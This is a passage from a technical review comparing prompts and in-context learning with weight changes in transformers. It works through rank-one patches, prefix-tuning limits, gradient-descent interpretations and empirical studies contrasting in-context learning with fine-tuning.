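$$M = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which maps (2, 0) to (0, 1), just what the prompt added. The second column could hold any numbers, because it multiplies the zero in a. The minimum-norm condition sets it to zero.

The derivation assumes very little. It holds even for a meaningless prompt and for a model with random weights, and Dherin and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could replace the attention layer. So the fact that a patch exists is not evidence that the model has learned anything from the prompt. The patch also doesn't save any computation, because we have to run the model with the prompt to find δ. In this respect it resembles the oracle that Adila and Cooper used for steering, which required a finished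 fine-tuned model.

### Whole networks and modern blocks

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries δ around the MLP, and a patch to W can't supply that part. If the MLP has an output bias, adding δ to that bias supplies it. The full patch for one token is then a rank-one matrix and a vector that acts like a steering vector for that token alone.

The argument extends to a stack of blocks. Once the first patched block gives the right output, the second receives the same input as in the original model, so we can patch it in the same way, and so on up the stack. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each block's output with the patches matched its output with the prompt to about 10⁻⁶, so rounding errors stay small in a network of that size, which does not follow from the algebra alone.

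Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to the standard placement of LayerNorm and to every position in the sequence, and checked it on a five-layer regression model. Each position needs its own patch. Their theorem also shows that a patched block given only the final query can produce the output that the original block computed at an earlier position, even if that position held a different token, because the bias patch includes the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

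Llama and Gemma have no output bias in the MLP, and their gated MLPs apply two matrices to the input instead of one. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, give both input matrices a rank-one patch, using the normalized activations in place of a and a + δ. In Llama, a further rank-one patch to the MLP's output matrix supplies what the stream carried around the MLP. In Gemma, the model normalizes the MLP's output and then multiplies it entry by entry by a trained vector m, so Goldwaser and colleagues change m:

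$$\Delta m = \frac{v_C - v}{u} \quad \text{(entry by entry)},$$

where v_C and v are the stream after attention with and without the prompt, and u is the normalized output before the multiplication. If the prompt shifts one entry by 0.5 and u is 0.001 there, that entry of m has to change by 500. If u is exactly zero, no change to m is enough.

Tests of the patches on Gemma 3 1B used prompts such as a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model without the prompt always chose the same next token as the original model with the prompt. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens. A more stable version, which puts most of the correction into the output matrix, raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon-7B and, with an image in the prompt, on Gemma 3 4B.

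In these tests, Goldwaser and colleagues computed new weight patches for every token, each time absorbing the prompt and all the text generated so far. When the patched and original models chose different tokens, both continued from the original model's choice. The tests therefore don't show that a model can keep its prompt in its weights while it generates text.

The patches also reveal little about where the model processes the prompt. Even when a prompt affects every layer, patching the last block alone can in principle reproduce its full effect, although Goldwaser and colleagues found this numerically unreliable. They acknowledge that a patch's existence does not show that the model runs the corresponding learning algorithm.

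### Why one patch cannot replace the prompt

The exact patch is a level 1 match because it reproduces the prompt's effect on one input. The patch from the example adds nothing for a query with a = (0, 3), because its only nonzero entry multiplies the zero. If the prompt adds δ = (0, 1) for this query too, the patch reproduces none of that change.

We can instead fit one static matrix to both queries. Its first row is zero and its second row is (1/2, 1/3), so it maps both (2, 0) and (0, 3) to (0, 1). But for a third query with a = (2, 3) and the same δ, the matrix gives (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). If we include the third query in the fit, all three outputs are wrong. The least-squares solution gives second entries of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, when each should be 1.

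A bias of (0, 1) would be correct for all three only because δ is the same for each. In this simple block, a static matrix M and bias c replace the prompt exactly only if Wδ = Ma + c for every query. Attention generally doesn't satisfy this, because how much it takes from each prompt token depends on the query.

Linear attention, which omits the softmax, is an exception. There, the prompt's contribution is

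$$\delta = \sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = Sq, \qquad S = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top,$$

where q is the query vector and the sum runs over the prompt's keys and values. The matrix S is the same for every query. If the query is the only token left after we remove the prompt, adding SW_q to the value matrix reproduces the prompt exactly, whatever the query is. With several tokens left, the edited value matrix would also change what they pass to one another. With a softmax, the weights depend on the query in a nonlinear way, so this method fails even for a lone query.

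Dherin and colleagues tested how well a static patch can approximate the effect of a prompt. They used a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs, and fitted a single matrix, which they call a "thought patch", to between 1 and 100 queries that shared a prompt. As the number of queries grew, the patched model's outputs on 100 new queries approached those of the original model with the prompt. This is good evidence for an approximate match at level 2, on a very simple task.

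Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried the same idea on Gemma 3 1B. For each layer, they ran the model on the same text with and without an instruction and fitted a vector and a matrix to the differences. The best constant vector is the mean difference, and many steering vectors are computed this way. They present this as a justification for the method, but the mean is only the best constant vector. If the instruction shifts half the activations by (0, 1) and the other half by (0, −1), the mean is zero and adding it does nothing.

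The matrix has an exact formula as well:

$$M = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\, a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the activations aᵢ span the whole space. With fewer activations than dimensions, many matrices fit the data equally well but give different outputs on new inputs.

The table gives their results, in percent. For translation, the score measures similarity to the right answer, not exact matches.

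| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Static patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| French word to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The arithmetic results are less conclusive than they look, because they are the best of ten training steps on a test set of 20 examples. The drop from 79.0% to 47.6% on one of the other three tasks is a clear failure, although Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results on those tasks as highly comparable to prompting.

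In another task, the instruction was to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The patch and the prompt each reduced toxicity to about 6%. However, the patched model's outputs were less similar to the reference rewrites (62, compared with 68 for the prompt), so they probably kept less of the original meaning.

Mazzawi and colleagues put an invented dictionary of keys and values in the prompt, turned it into a patch, and asked the patched model for the values. With 32 entries, accuracy was 91% when they worded the questions as they had while making the patch, and 42.7% when they used other wordings. With four entries, it was 100% and 83.3%, respectively. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest that better regularization might help.

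### Is the patch a gradient step?

As the prompt grows by one token at a time, the patch for a given query changes a little with each token. Dherin and colleagues show that each change has the form of a gradient descent step:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - \eta \nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W).$$

Here η is 1/‖a‖², and Δᵢ depends on how much the next prompt token changes the attention output. The loss Lᵢ changes at every step.

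The gradient descent form is an algebraic consequence of adding updates, as the paper itself notes, so it does not show that a prompt trains the model. Any sequence of numbers can be written this way. For example, the sequence 3, 5, 4 changes by +2 and then by −1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 produces exactly these changes if the loss is −2W at the first step and W at the second.

Any substantive claim therefore has to rest on what the updates look like. Dherin and colleagues gave a one-layer regression model a growing list of examples in its prompt and computed the patch each time. Separately, they trained the same MLP matrix on the same examples by gradient descent. Both procedures lowered the test loss in similar ways, and their updates pointed in similar directions. The algebra doesn't guarantee this resemblance. But the experiment used a single layer, a simple task, and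 a learning rate tuned for the comparison, so it leaves open whether in-context learning in language models follows gradient descent on the examples.

They also compared attention with a recurrent network. Attention's updates shrank toward zero as the prompt grew, but the recurrent network's stayed unstable. They suggest that this difference explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. A simpler reason for the shrinking is that softmax attention takes a weighted average, and adding one token to a long list usually changes its average very little.

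### What a prompt cannot do to attention

So far, we have started with a prompt and looked for a weight change with the same effect. Avoiding training requires the reverse, a prompt that does what the training would have done. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that some weight changes have no such prompt.

Two methods use trained vectors in place of an ordinary prompt. A soft prompt replaces the embeddings of the prompt tokens with trained vectors, which need not correspond to any word. Prefix-tuning trains separate vectors for the first few positions in every attention layer. A prefix can imitate any soft prompt, and a soft prompt can imitate any ordinary prompt, so any limit on what a prefix can do applies to all three.

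Take one attention head, and let sᵢⱼ be the score between content tokens i and j. Without a prefix, the share of attention that token i gives to token j is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}.$$

A prefix vector p at this layer adds one term to the denominator and changes nothing else:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ip}} + \sum_r e^{s_{ir}}} = (1 - \alpha_i)\,A_{ij},$$

where αᵢ is the share that now goes to the prefix. All the content tokens lose the same proportion. If a token gave 75% of its attention to one word and 25% to another, a prefix that takes 20% leaves them with 60% and 20%. The ratio is still three to one, and no prefix can change it. Training can, because it changes the query and key matrices that determine the scores.

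The head's output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these shares. With tᵢ for the output without the prefix, the new output is

$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_v p + (1 - \alpha_i)\,t_i.$$

Petrov and colleagues describe this as a bias in a constant direction, since W_v p is the same vector for every input and only its weight αᵢ varies. The description is slightly misleading because the original output tᵢ also shrinks. The total change, αᵢ(W_v p − tᵢ), moves each output toward W_v p, so its direction depends on tᵢ, and a prefix is not quite a steering vector even in a single layer. For example, if W_v p is (0, 10), an output of (3, 1) moves in the direction (−3, 9) and one of (1, 3) moves in the direction (−1, 7).

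For a single head and a prompt of one vector, this change is also the δ of the token patch. It depends on the query through both αᵢ and tᵢ, so in general no static patch can match it exactly.

A longer prefix has several vectors, and the output moves toward a mixture of them. The mixture could vary with the input, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes divided attention among their vectors in nearly the same way for every input.

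### How far the limit reaches

The result about relative attention holds for a layer whose content inputs are unchanged. In a deeper model, as Petrov and colleagues point out, the prefix has already changed the first layer's outputs, so the scores in the second layer change too, and the ratios between them can change. A steering vector can similarly redirect attention in the next layer. The prefix still can't change the matrix that the second layer uses to compare two tokens.

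Their experiments with small transformers show that the limit can matter. They trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and a prefix of one vector reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse this.

The results were very different when Petrov and colleagues pretrained a model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in training indicated which task to do. A prefix could then make the model do any one of the four with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix reached 93% on a new task that combined two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one, but only 1% on a task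 that required counting how often each digit occurred.

The counting task allowed a fairer comparison with training, because a prefix of 12 vectors has exactly as many parameters as a rank-one LoRA update to the MLPs of a four-layer model. LoRA reached 92% accuracy and the prefix reached 0%, so the number of parameters can't explain the prefix's failure.

Petrov and colleagues attribute it to the need for new attention patterns. But LoRA trained only the MLPs here, so it couldn't change the first layer's attention pattern either. It could change what each token passed to the next layer, in a way that depended on the token. Control over the MLPs may therefore matter as much as control over attention.

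They note that most of their problems are toy problems and that large pretrained models may behave differently. A prompt can select and combine far more skills in a model that has learned thousands of them in pretraining.

### Theorems that seem to say the opposite

Several papers prove that prompts are universal, meaning that they can make a transformer approximate any function in a large class. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves this for sequence-to-sequence functions whose output changes at a limited rate. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review, describes a similar proof for prefix-tuning, in which the transformer needs only one attention head and its depth grows in proportion to sequence length. The proof in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only short prompts, using an eight-layer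 transformer with a specially designed activation function.

These results are compatible with the limit because they show only that there is *some* transformer that a prompt can turn into any function in the class, much as there are computers that can run any program. Someone with a pretrained model has to take the weights as they are. In an extreme example from Petrov and colleagues, one matrix in an MLP is zero and all the information has to pass through it, so no prefix can bring the information back.

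They also prove a universality result of their own by constructing, for any vocabulary, a transformer in which one soft prompt vector can specify any mapping from an input token to an output token. The vector works as a lookup table with one entry for each possible input, and the model only reads out the right entry. This requires weights built for the purpose, but no new attention pattern. An ordinary prompt token could not specify every mapping, because a vocabulary of V tokens offers only V choices and there are Vⱽ possible mappings.

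Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They draw the weights of a single attention layer at random and show that, almost surely, a soft prompt exists for every function in a broad class of continuous functions. The prompt contains one vector for each of n sample points xᵢ. They choose the vectors so that the query x gives each point a share of attention in proportion to

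$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where h sets how quickly the share falls with distance. The output is then an average of the function's values at the sample points, with the nearest ones counting most.

This doesn't conflict with the proof about relative attention either. The query is the only content token, so there are no ratios between content tokens to change. Hsu and Lai raise the prompt's scores until the query barely attends to itself. This makes α close to 1 in the formula for t′ᵢ, so the prompt supplies nearly all of t′ᵢ and the query only determines which parts of the prompt to use. A task like sorting is different because the answer depends on how the content tokens compare with one another.

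The construction can also need very long prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β, at most 1, measures the function's smoothness and d is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. The dimension d can be much smaller than the number of entries in each input. With d = 10 and β = 1, halving the error requires a prompt 64 times as long.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find limits on prompting without analyzing attention. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities for the tasks in its pretraining data and updates them as it processes the input. A good prompt is evidence that points to the right task. Prompting works well if pretraining covered the task, but no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. They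 conclude that some target tasks have no optimal prompt and require changing the weights.

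## Does learning from examples in the prompt match fine-tuning on them?

Two papers from December 2022 propose that in-context learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, is a form of gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues argue that attention layers can fit a small model, such as a linear regression, to the examples during the forward pass. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues argue that the examples act like gradient steps on the language model itself. If Dai and colleagues are right, examples in a prompt could stand in for fine-tuning. Fitting a small model within the activations might explain how in-context learning works, but it wouldn't be equivalent to fine-tuning the language model.

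### One attention layer, one gradient step

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the prompt contains N examples. Each is a single token that holds an input xᵢ and its target yᵢ side by side. The last token holds the query x, with a zero where the answer should go. Suppose we fit a linear model Wx to the examples by minimizing

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wx_i - y_i\|^2.$$

One gradient step from W = 0 gives

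$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad \Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Linear attention computes the same sum if its keys and queries are the inputs and its values are the targets. The score between example i and the query is then xᵢ·x, and the layer sums the targets weighted by these scores.

Take two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (1, 1) with y₂ = 3. The linear rule that fits both is W = (2, 1), so the right answer for the query (1, 2) is 4. With η = 1, one gradient step gives

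$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2\,(1,0) + 3\,(1,1)\big] = (2.5,\ 1.5),$$

which predicts 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. The attention layer never computes ΔW. Its scores are 1 and 3, and ½(2 × 1 + 3 × 3) is also 5.5.

The layer updates the example tokens too, replacing each target with the part that the step left unexplained. The targets become 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 4 = −1. A second layer with the same weights adds ½(−0.5 × 1 − 1 × 3) = −1.75 to the prediction, which brings it to 3.75, the same as after two gradient steps. (In the actual construction, the values have the opposite sign and the model flips the final answer.)

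The match holds for every query, so within this setting it goes well beyond level 1. But W is part of the regression model, and fine-tuning the transformer on the two examples would not change any of the transformer's own weights in this way.

### What small transformers learn

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. After a correction for scale, the trained weights approximately matched the constructed ones. The layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, even when the inputs were larger than any in training.

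Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs before each step. The match is a little less impressive for a five-layer model, because the researchers had to tune ten extra numbers to get it.

For one layer, there is a proof. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, consider regression problems with Gaussian inputs and random true weights. They show that the best possible linear attention layer takes one step of the form

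$$w_1 = w_0 - A\,\nabla R(w_0),$$

where R is the squared error on the prompt's examples. The matrix A, called a preconditioner, sets a different step size for each direction. If λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction, the step size there is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where n is the number of examples. With ten examples and variances of 4 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63. As n grows, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances, and a single step then lands close to the exact solution. The layer's training has built knowledge of typical inputs into the step, which plain gradient descent on the prompt's examples would lack.

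*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a different distribution of data. For deeper models in general, Ahn and colleagues prove only that certain critical points of the training loss correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. A critical point may not be the best solution or the one that training reaches.

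Real language models use softmax attention, and von Oswald and colleagues found a weaker match with gradient descent when they added it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product xᵢ·x with a nonlinear similarity. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues gave another construction, which uses several layers with MLPs to take a single gradient step. They found that small models trained on regression behaved like gradient descent and larger ones more like exact least squares.

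### The evidence from pretrained language models

Dai and colleagues start from the matrix S of the previous section. In linear attention, a prompt acts on a query through S, which is a sum of products of values and keys. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products to the weights, with error signals in place of the values, so they call the values "meta-gradients". But S has this form for any prompt, including nonsense, so their claim that learning from examples in the prompt resembles fine-tuning depends on experiments.

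Researchers tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order, making one pass through the data and changing only the matrices that compute keys and values. With examples in the prompt, the smaller model correctly answered 85.6% of the questions that its original version had got wrong and its fine-tuned version had got right. For the larger model, the figure was 89.4%.

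This measure leaves out the questions that only ICL gets right. On the sentiment task SST-2, the smaller model's accuracy was 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with ICL, so the two must have given different answers to at least 18.8% of the questions, which is a clear failure at level 2. Any accurate method would also score well on the measure. On SST-2, ICL was right on 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, about the same as on all questions. On SST-5, which has five labels, ICL was right on 66.7% of the corrected questions and 45.0% of all questions, so the overlap there is better evidence of a connection.

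Dai and colleagues also measured whether the two methods push the attention layers' outputs in the same direction. The cosine similarity between the changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random outputs. (It would be 1 if the directions were identical.)

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look alike. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and the two methods add vectors r and r′ of length √3, at right angles to z and to each other. Both new outputs have length 2, so after rescaling the changes are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. The shared term −z/2 gives them a cosine similarity of 1/4, slightly above both averages that Dai and colleagues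 reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model without rescaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then ran the comparison on models without pretraining, which can't learn from examples in the prompt. The table averages their results over five tasks. Both rows compare the two methods' changes without rescaling.

| Cosine similarity of the changes in | Pretrained model | Only embeddings and normalization pretrained | No pretraining |
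|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Pretraining makes no difference to the similarity for attention outputs, so that similarity can't be a sign of learned gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues say more generally that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, but on average the pretrained model does better on attention scores, so a weak resemblance may remain.

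Deutch and colleagues also point out that information flows differently in the two methods. In a forward pass, layer 5's output depends only on layers 1 to 4. In fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on gradients from all the later layers. A forward pass can't copy this, because the later layers haven't run yet. They therefore tried a form of gradient descent in which updates don't depend on later layers. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and uses the error to update that layer alone. Averaged over all six tasks, this raised the similarity of the output changes from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of the score changes from 0.267 to 0.336, both of which are still low.

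### Sparse weights and the order of examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, also object to the constructions. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only the products of certain matrices matter. Rotating the keys and queries together fills in many of the zeros without changing any attention score. It would be better to compare the rank of the products, which rotations don't affect.

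A stronger objection is that ICL depends on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on the average loss over all examples gives the same result in any order, so if ICL were equivalent to it, shuffling the examples in the prompt would change nothing. Shen and colleagues put eight news articles with their topics in LLaMA 7B's prompt in ten different orders. Across these orders, the output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with optimizers that can depend on order. This rules out an exact equivalence, including with a hidden regression that uses all the examples at once, but not a rough one.

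Shen and colleagues also compared the ten likeliest next tokens under each method. ICL and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two ICL runs with the examples in different orders. However, most pairs of fine-tuned models from different learning rates and stages of training also shared few. The gap between ICL and fine-tuning is therefore less remarkable when compared with the differences between training runs. Fine-tuning for 200 epochs on eight examples or fewer is also likely to be erratic. On the news task, accuracy was 42% with eight training examples and 69% with 512.

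The claim that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning on a pretrained model's own weights has little support left. The claim about small models trained on regression holds up much better, though von Oswald and colleagues said from the start that it might explain only part of a complex process. Shen and colleagues concede that they tested a very general hypothesis and couldn't search every part of the model for a hidden regression.

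Others have proposed a different internal learning algorithm. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) describes two such proposals. Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and converges much faster than gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that unusual examples in a prompt influence language models more than expected ones do, as they would if the model were learning from its errors. Both proposals could be true without making ICL interchangeable with fine-tuning.

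### Gradient descent or nearest neighbors?

Narnoli and Surdeanu compared in-context learning with simple classifiers. For each test question in six text classification datasets, they retrieved up to 30 similar examples. They gave the same examples to three language models as a prompt, to a logistic regression as training data, and to a nearest-neighbor classifier, which picks the most common label among the examples. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. It is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

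With 20 examples, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the nearest-neighbor classifier, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on AG News, 0.46 on SST-2 and −0.02 on a task of detecting machine-generated text. Both methods were about 88% accurate on AG News. If their errors were unrelated, kappa would be about 0.7, so they tended to make the same mistakes. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate and the nearest-neighbor classifier 73%, presumably because the language model could already recognize sentiment.

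Agreement was higher on datasets where human annotators had judged more of the retrieved examples to be relevant. The correlation was 0.80, but it is based on six datasets, and Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause.

On average, the language models were slightly closer to nearest neighbors than to logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbors than like gradient descent, but a single gradient step from zero also resembles nearest neighbors. In the two-example calculation, the prediction was a sum of the targets weighted by how similar each input was to the query, and von Oswald and colleagues note the same connection. The result is therefore evidence against the models acting like a linear classifier trained for many steps, but not against an attention layer taking one or two gradient steps. The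 comparison also doesn't test fine-tuning, because the logistic regression used fixed embeddings from a separate model.

### Learning an artificial language

In comparisons on ordinary text, the model may also have seen the task, or even the test questions, in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial languages. A grammar generates strings of symbols, and the model has to learn from sample strings which others are valid. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They either fine-tuned each model on the strings or put the same strings in its prompt, then checked whether it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

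Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. ICL varied much more, with averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral models when the prompt held up to 32 strings. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning scored higher in most models, although ICL came close in Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B.

A theorem in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) helps interpret such a lead when the examples and queries are drawn independently from the same task. If all the examples fit in the context window and the model's memory of them is intact, the information needed for the answer is already available to the model. Any advantage of fine-tuning is then a lower bound on how much the model loses by failing to use that information. The theorem measures the advantage differently from Ghosh and colleagues, so their scores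 can't be used in it directly, but it still suggests that the weaker models' problem lies in reading the context. The paper also proves that a fine-tuned model that can store too little never matches ICL, no matter how much data it gets.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the new languages. The two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. These similar scores don't establish a match at level 3, because the two methods could be succeeding on different strings.

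If two learners have similar inductive biases (tendencies in how they generalize), they should have lower losses on the same strings. For individual strings from the original language, the correlation between the two methods' losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The methods therefore agreed best when neither had learned the language well. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a prompt to predict the result of a long fine-tuning run.

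ICL also depended on which symbols the language used. It did worst with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, while fine-tuning handled them better. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found a similar effect in the Pythia models, which could continue patterns of random tokens, and so weren't just recalling memorized text, but did worse when the tokens were rare. They conclude that ICL isn't a symbolic algorithm that works the same way on any input. ICL could still work by gradient descent, since that would also do worse with poor representations of the tokens.

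The artificial languages contain no meaning, so the result outside the training distribution may not hold for ordinary text. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs, fine-tuning generalized better to new kinds of input than learning from examples in the prompt.

### Reversals and deductions

Facts can give the opposite result. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. One dataset describes fictional celebrities in sentences that begin with the name, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of…". In the test, the model sees the description and must choose the name from four options. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was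 near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names that had appeared after a description in other training sentences.

This is a large mismatch at level 3. The fine-tuned model had seen the same facts but could use them in only one direction.

Other tests gave smaller differences. On syllogisms with invented words ("All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."), fine-tuning did better than chance, and ICL did much better than fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented words. Here fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the training data supported the same conclusions, but ICL still did better. Both methods did poorly when the training data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer what followed from that.

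Weights can hold the missing conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset performed about as well as ICL on the celebrity reversals, and in many cases better on the network of facts. So there is a weight change that generalizes as the prompt does, much as there is an exact patch for a single query, but ordinary training on the original sentences doesn't produce it.

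### Similar scores with different activations

Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt can also produce matching accuracy while the models' internal states differ. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models until they were about as accurate as with five examples in the prompt, then looked for clusters in the activations of the last token.

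With five examples in the prompt, the early layers grouped questions by subject. On a scale where 0 means no relation between clusters and subjects and 1 means a perfect one, Llama 3 8B reached 0.82, versus less than 0.27 without examples. In the fine-tuned model, the early clusters were fewer and less distinct, but activations in the second half of the network grouped more clearly by answer letter. Part of the early difference may arise because the benchmark supplies five examples for each subject, so questions on the same subject can share much of their prompt.

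In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared activations directly in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. At the answer tokens, the attention outputs under in-context learning (ICL) and after fine-tuning on the same examples had low cosine similarity, especially in the middle layers. The models' final outputs also differed. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3 4B with four examples. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. SciQ and QASC are sets of science questions.

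| Examples from | Tested on | ICL accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | ICL calibration error | Fine-tuning calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | SciQ | 87.7 | 88.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| SciQ | QASC | 56.5 | 76.5 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| AG News | AG News | 30.0 | 27.9 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

On SciQ, the two methods have almost the same accuracy and calibration. On QASC, fine-tuning is 20 points ahead, a failure at level 3 that testing only on SciQ would have missed. On AG News, both accuracies are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the fine-tuned model is far more confident in its answers. The output probabilities therefore differ greatly, which is a failure at level 2 that comparing accuracy alone would not reveal.

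Mishra and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding a step before the usual fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations with examples in the prompt, then trained a LoRA update to reproduce those activations without the examples. On SST-2, this raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.4% and lowered the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.06. Matching activations without the fine-tuning step was less reliable. When the model had to write out its answers to SciQ, accuracy was 6.9%, compared with 37.5% for in-context learning.

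The weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost at right angles to those from activation matching. Mishra and colleagues infer that fine-tuning alone practically can't reach the solutions that activation matching finds. If so, the two kinds of model might respond differently to further training, which is the question at level 4, but Mishra and colleagues didn't test this. Their inference also needs a comparison between two ordinary fine-tuning runs. LoRA updates start from random matrices, so two such runs with different starting points might overlap just as little.

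## Can one extracted vector replace the examples or the training?

Mishra and colleagues trained weights to reproduce many of the activations a prompt causes. An activation task vector carries over only one activation, from a single token at a single layer. If that is enough, a model can process the examples once to make the vector, then answer any number of queries without them.

### Extracting the vector

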